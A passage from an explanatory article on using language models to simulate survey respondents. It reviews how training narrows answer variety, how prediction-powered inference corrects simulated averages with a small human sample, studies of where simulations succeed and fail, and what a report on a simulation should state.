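| After better and worse answers | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| After checkable rewards | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.93 |

The spread halved overall in the first stage, and the later stages hardly changed it. If other models behave the same way, training on people's preferences is not the main cause, though it is often blamed. The spread also shrank much more for countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia than for Western ones. Ziaei suspects that the models were trained on less text from the non-Western countries but did not measure this.

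The base model's answers varied more than human answers did. Its average error was larger, and its share of exactly right answers was about the same (50.3%, compared with 51.2% after the first stage of training), so some of the variety that training removed was probably noise. Still, of all the models Ziaei tested, the base model had the overall distribution of answers closest to the human one.

Training on survey answers narrowed the spread further. When Ziaei trained the second-stage model on answers to other questions from the same survey, its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the overall spread of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 times the human value. In Nigeria it fell to 0.11. One would expect this from training that rewards the most likely answer, because if the persona doesn't determine what a person will say, a model can improve its accuracy by ignoring the less common answers.

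None of these comparisons proves that assistant training causes the loss of variety, because the prompt changed along with the training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Ziaei gave the base model a plain text to complete and the trained versions a chat. Grief-Albert and colleagues likewise gave their base models an interview transcript to continue. A fairer test would give both versions the same text to complete, ideally with a personality questionnaire and personas based on real people.

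Even if training is the cause, it is unclear how it has this effect. Grief-Albert and colleagues consider two possibilities. A trained model may play its usual assistant character, which then plays the person, so that every simulated person has something of the assistant in them. Or training may make all of the model's answers less random. Raising the temperature makes answers more random, but it restores little variety once training has made one answer almost certain. The second possibility therefore remains open, even though going from a temperature of 0 to 1 in Ziaei's model trained on survey answers changed only 3.7% of the answers and left the spread almost unchanged.

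## Correcting simulated answers with human data and choosing a use

A researcher who has some human answers can measure how simulated answers differ from them and allow for the difference, whatever its cause. How much this helps depends on what the simulated answers are for.

### Tuning a simulation or measuring its error

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts tuning a simulation with correcting it. To tune a simulation, researchers adjust the prompt, the model or its settings until the simulated answers look like human answers to similar questions, then treat its answers to new questions as if people had given them. To correct one, they put the new questions to a random subsample of people, use those people's answers to estimate the simulation's error, and subtract it. Hullman and colleagues consider tuning useful for exploration,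 but only correction comes with a statistical guarantee.

A close match on average does not provide that guarantee. Suppose half of a company's staff are managers, and a simulation puts managers' stress 0.2 points too high and everyone else's 0.2 points too low. The overall average is right, but the difference between the groups is off by 0.4 points, which may be more than the real difference. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

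Tuning also leaves many choices to the researcher. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic details, and whether the model saw the items together. The people had filled in two scales, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings about Black and White Americans. The correlation between the scales was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. In one set-up with GPT-3.5, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18.

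Some of this spread is chance, because with 85 people, sampling noise alone would scatter that many correlations between roughly −0.1 and 0.5. The rest comes from choices that a researcher could defend in a methods section, so someone who wanted a particular result could probably get it.

Picking the set-up that best matches some human data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Cummins chose the best set-up using half of the people, where it gave a correlation of 0.169, close to the human value of 0.165. On the other half, it gave −0.02, while the human value was 0.357. The human correlation differed so much between the halves because the sample was too small to choose a set-up by. Selection worked better in a reanalysis of Argyle and colleagues' test of relations between survey answers, which used 500 respondents. The simulated pattern of associations correlated between 0.23 and 0.84 with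 the human one, depending on the set-up. The best set-up had a correlation of 0.88 on the half used to choose it and 0.80 on the other half.

A set-up that is good for one purpose may be bad for another. In the first study, set-ups that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales.

### Subtracting the error

The company in the earlier example has Big Five answers from all 5,000 of its employees and wants to know about their stress. It asks 100 of them, chosen at random, to rate "I often feel under pressure at work" from 1 to 5, and their average is 3.4. It also simulates all 5,000 employees' answers to this item. The simulated average is 3.8 for the same 100 people and 3.9 for the other 4,900.

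The simulation is 0.4 points too high for the people it can be checked on, so the company subtracts 0.4 from the large simulated average:

corrected mean = 3.9 − (3.8 − 3.4) = 3.5

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few real measurements with many predictions. The same sum in a different order shows what the simulation contributes:

corrected mean = 3.4 + (3.9 − 3.8) = 3.5

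The estimate starts from the human average and adds 0.1 because the simulated answers are slightly higher for the other employees than for the 100. If all the simulated answers were a full point higher, the result would be the same, because a constant error cancels out. The simulation can't improve the estimate if its answers don't reflect differences between people.

The correction works only if the 100 employees are a random sample or the company knows how likely each person was to be chosen. If only people with time to spare reply, the company learns the simulation's error only for them. The company must also use the same model and prompt for both groups, and must not have tuned them on the 100 answers it uses for the correction.

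### What 100 human answers become worth

The 0.1 points may reflect a real difference between the groups or noise in the simulation, so it makes sense to add only part of it:

corrected mean = human mean + λ × (simulated mean of the others − simulated mean of the 100)

A weight λ of 1 gives the correction above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out how precise the result is. Let *n* be the number of human answers, σ_h and σ_s the standard deviations of human and simulated answers, and ρ the correlation between them across people. If the number of simulated people is unlimited,

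variance at full weight = (σ_h² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_hσ_s) / *n*

variance at the best weight = σ_h² (1 − ρ²) / *n*, where λ = ρσ_h / σ_s.

The mean of *n* human answers alone has a variance of σ_h² / *n*, so adding simulated answers at the best weight makes the estimate as precise as one from *n* / (1 − ρ²) human answers. With a correlation of 0.2, about what the digital twins achieved in new studies, 100 human answers become equivalent to 100 / 0.96 = 104. Simulating the entire workforce therefore improves the company's estimate only as much as asking four more employees would.

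The table shows what 100 human answers are worth at other correlations.

| Correlation across people | Best weight | Full weight, simulated spread 0.6 times human | Full weight, equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 89 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 119 | 114 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 156 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 250 | 250 |

At full weight and a correlation of 0.2, the company would do better to discard the simulation. Full weight improves on the human answers alone only if the correlation ρ is greater than σ_s / (2σ_h), where σ_s and σ_h are the standard deviations of the simulated and human answers. This threshold is 0.3 when simulated answers vary 0.6 times as much as human ones and 0.5 when they vary equally. Making simulated answers more varied without making them more accurate therefore makes the full-weight correction worse. If the company's simulated answers vary 0.6 times as much as the human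 ones, the best weight is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, and the corrected mean is 3.43 instead of 3.5.

Richer personas would make the correction more effective. With the correlation of 0.56 for trait scores simulated from two-hour interviews, 100 human answers would give as precise an estimate as 146 would alone. But the company would also have to interview the other 4,900 employees, and those who agreed to a two-hour interview would surely answer the question themselves. The correction is more attractive when the detailed records already exist.

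The company also has to estimate the best weight from its 100 employees. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the adjustable weight, describes the result as never worse than using the human data alone, which is true of very large samples. For small samples, *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the answers follow a normal distribution, the correction helps only when the correlation exceeds 1 / √(*n* − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 people and 0.24 for 20. By that paper's formula, the company's 104 falls to 103.

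Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the confidence interval also makes the interval too narrow. In one of Mani and colleagues' tests, on protein data with 20 real measurements, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Choosing the weight on one half of the people, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results corrects this. For the company, this lowers the 103 to 102.

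Gains in real studies have been similarly small. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 100 human answers to correct simulated averages for daily calorie intake and two opinion questions. They compared four ways of simulating, with GPT-4o mini and three small open models.

| | Average error of the estimate | What 100 human answers were worth |
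|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35–86% | – |
| Corrected at full weight | 7–19% | 57–68 |
| Corrected at the estimated best weight | 3–5% | 101–107 |

The largest gain was 14%, for calorie intake, where the persona drew on what the person had eaten on an earlier day. Stronger models may do better, but a large simulated sample doesn't guarantee a large gain. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions.

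Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its results, and recommend using most of them for correction. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) takes their comparison as evidence that prompting, fine-tuning and correction complement each other. That fits the formulas, since a better prompt can raise the correlation and correction then removes the remaining bias.

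Hullman and colleagues raise the possibility that by the time researchers have enough human answers to estimate the simulation's error well, they may no longer need the simulation. A few percent more precision could still be worth the effort, for example in a health study that pays a lot for each participant.

### Where simulations do better and worse

A simulation can be useful without correction if it is accurate enough for the question at hand. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens, using a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same people for years. They built personas from information collected before 2023 and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 play them to predict later answers. Each of the two tasks covered 500 people.

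GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers to the panel's regular questionnaires when given no information about the person, 50.7% when given 34 background facts, and 53.1% when given a summary of the person's earlier answers plus the most relevant ones word for word. Answer distributions improved much more, with their distance from the human distributions falling from 0.53 to 0.31 on a measure where 0 means identical. But when Jia and colleagues sorted people into types by their answers, the simulated answers produced almost entirely different types from the human answers.

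The simulated distributions were closest to the human ones on family, politics and religion. They were furthest off on social integration and on leisure and personality, so personality questionnaires may be particularly hard to simulate accurately. Jia and colleagues suggest that questions on social integration, leisure and personality depend more on experience and self-assessment than on the facts in a persona.

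Individual answers were most accurate on questions that people mostly answer alike, for people who give common answers, and on questions with few options. Some of this is unsurprising, since a random guess between two options is right half the time, and guessing the most common answer works well when most people agree. Jia and colleagues compared the personas with the model's answers without a persona, but not with the most common human answer, so it is unclear how much the personas improve accuracy on the easy questions.

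In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave two Claude and two Llama models the demographics of real respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They compared the models with a baseline, a lookup table of the most common answer among other people with similar demographics. On 10 American questions, the best model tied with the table at 58.9% accuracy, and an ordinary regression reached 62.2%. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, the table got 38.8% and the best model 27.7%.

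The models reproduced the distribution of answers in a whole population much better, especially when the prompt requested a probability for each option instead of one answer. They were weak at reproducing differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Suchecki and Florès found the same over-determination in Europe.

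Chen, Zhu and Zheng worked out how this would affect a marketing team that wants to target the group with the strongest views. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made the gap between the highest and lowest groups more than twice its real size. It picked the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The human percentages come from the full surveys, but the simulated ones come from only about 100 respondents per question. If 100 people fall evenly into seven political groups and opinion in each group is truly split in half, chance alone produces a gap of about 36 points between the highest and lowest group. A human sample of that size would often point to the wrong group too. But the most extreme gaps are too large for chance to explain. On whether the government or individuals should provide for people, education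 groups differed by 74 points in the simulation and by less than 5 in the human surveys.

### Matching the use to the evidence

The table lists common uses and what a researcher needs to know before relying on simulated answers for them.

| Use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Drafting and pretesting items | Expert review, then a trial with real people |
| Piloting the direction of an effect | A record of predicting known effects, including cases with no effect |
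| Power calculation | Effect sizes and spreads from human data |
| Training labels | A test of the trained system on real people |
| Filling in missing answers | Accuracy for individuals on those items, compared with a regression |
| Replacing respondents | Human answers from a random subsample, for a correction |
| Describing one person | High correlations across people on each item, and trustworthy estimates of error |

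Drafting items is the safest use. Simulated respondents can help find confusing instructions or faulty attention checks, and a false alarm only means reviewing the draft again. People still answer the final version, so they can expose any problem the simulation missed. Choosing items by their simulated statistics is riskier, because simulated samples tend to inflate internal consistency and merge separate scales.

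A simulated pilot can help rank ideas. Cummins mentions a study in which GPT-4's estimates of 476 experimental effects correlated 0.85 with the real ones. Deciding whether an effect exists is harder. Hullman and colleagues report that in a replication of 156 experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose 20 of a researcher's 100 ideas are right. At those rates, the simulation would support about 16 of the right ideas and 66 of the wrong ones, so about 20% of the supported ideas would be right, the same as before the pilot. The two rates are the highest across models, so a well-chosen model may do better. Small effects, which psychologists usually study, are the most difficult.

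The Lithuanian audit showed that simulated effects and spreads are a poor guide for power calculations. Hullman and colleagues suggest instead using a model to generate several imaginary datasets, including some that violate the researcher's assumptions, to check whether the planned analysis still works.

Training labels, like those for ROME, only have to produce a system that works, but simulated answers that replace missing ones must meet a stricter standard. If the people who skipped a question are a random group, the others' answers can correct the simulated average, but people often skip questions for a reason. The correction also applies only to the average. As Krsteski and colleagues point out, it doesn't make the individual simulated answers valid, so a researcher who fills the gaps with them and then calculates correlations will get wrong results. When many people have answered the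 question, an ordinary regression usually fills the gaps better, or a copula if the relations between items matter.

The evidence for replacing respondents altogether is weakest for hard-to-reach groups, where replacement is most tempting, because few human answers exist to correct the simulated ones. Cummins doubts that simulations, already unreliable for typical survey respondents, will work for people who are rare in the training data. Even when human answers are available, Lin requires researchers to check, before comparing human and simulated scores directly, that a real and a simulated person with the same level of a trait are equally likely to choose each answer. Otherwise, the scores may differ only because the two use the scale differently.

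Correcting an average does not help describe one person. Lowering every simulated stress score by 0.4 would fix the company's average but leave each employee's rank among their colleagues unchanged. To find out whether a particular employee is stressed, the company should ask that employee.

### What a report must state

Readers can judge a simulation only if they know how the researcher produced it. Lin recommends reporting at least the exact prompts, raw replies, model version, settings and date, plus any departures from the plan. The exact prompt includes the order of the answer options. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng reversed that order on the American questions, about 10% of the Claude models' answers changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they repeated identical calls.

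The report should also give the number of repeats, the variance between and within personas, and the number of unusable answers. In the international part of that benchmark, 85% of the smallest Llama model's probability answers were unusable. Its accuracy was 18% if the researchers ignored those answers and 3% if they counted them as wrong.

The results need a comparison with human answers and with at least one baseline that uses no language model, reported separately for averages and for individuals. Finally, the report should describe every configuration that the researcher tried. Cummins recommends registering the target and the plausible configurations in advance, then plotting the result for each one, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice. For the company's study, with an invented model, such a statement might read:

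> On 2 and 3 November 2026 we simulated 5,000 employees' answers to one stress item with Parrot 3 (version 2026-09-14), at temperature 1 and low reasoning effort. The appendix contains the full prompt and all raw replies. Three calls for each of 200 personas gave a run-to-run variance of 0.05 and a between-persona variance of 0.31. We repeated 12 calls because the replies were unreadable. A random sample of 100 employees also answered the item, and their answers averaged 3.4. The simulated answers correlated 0.20 with theirs, while predictions from a cross-validated regression on the same Big Five answers correlated 0.28. The corrected mean at full weight was 3.5 with the prompt we registered in advance, and between 3.3 and 3.6 with the five other prompts we tried.
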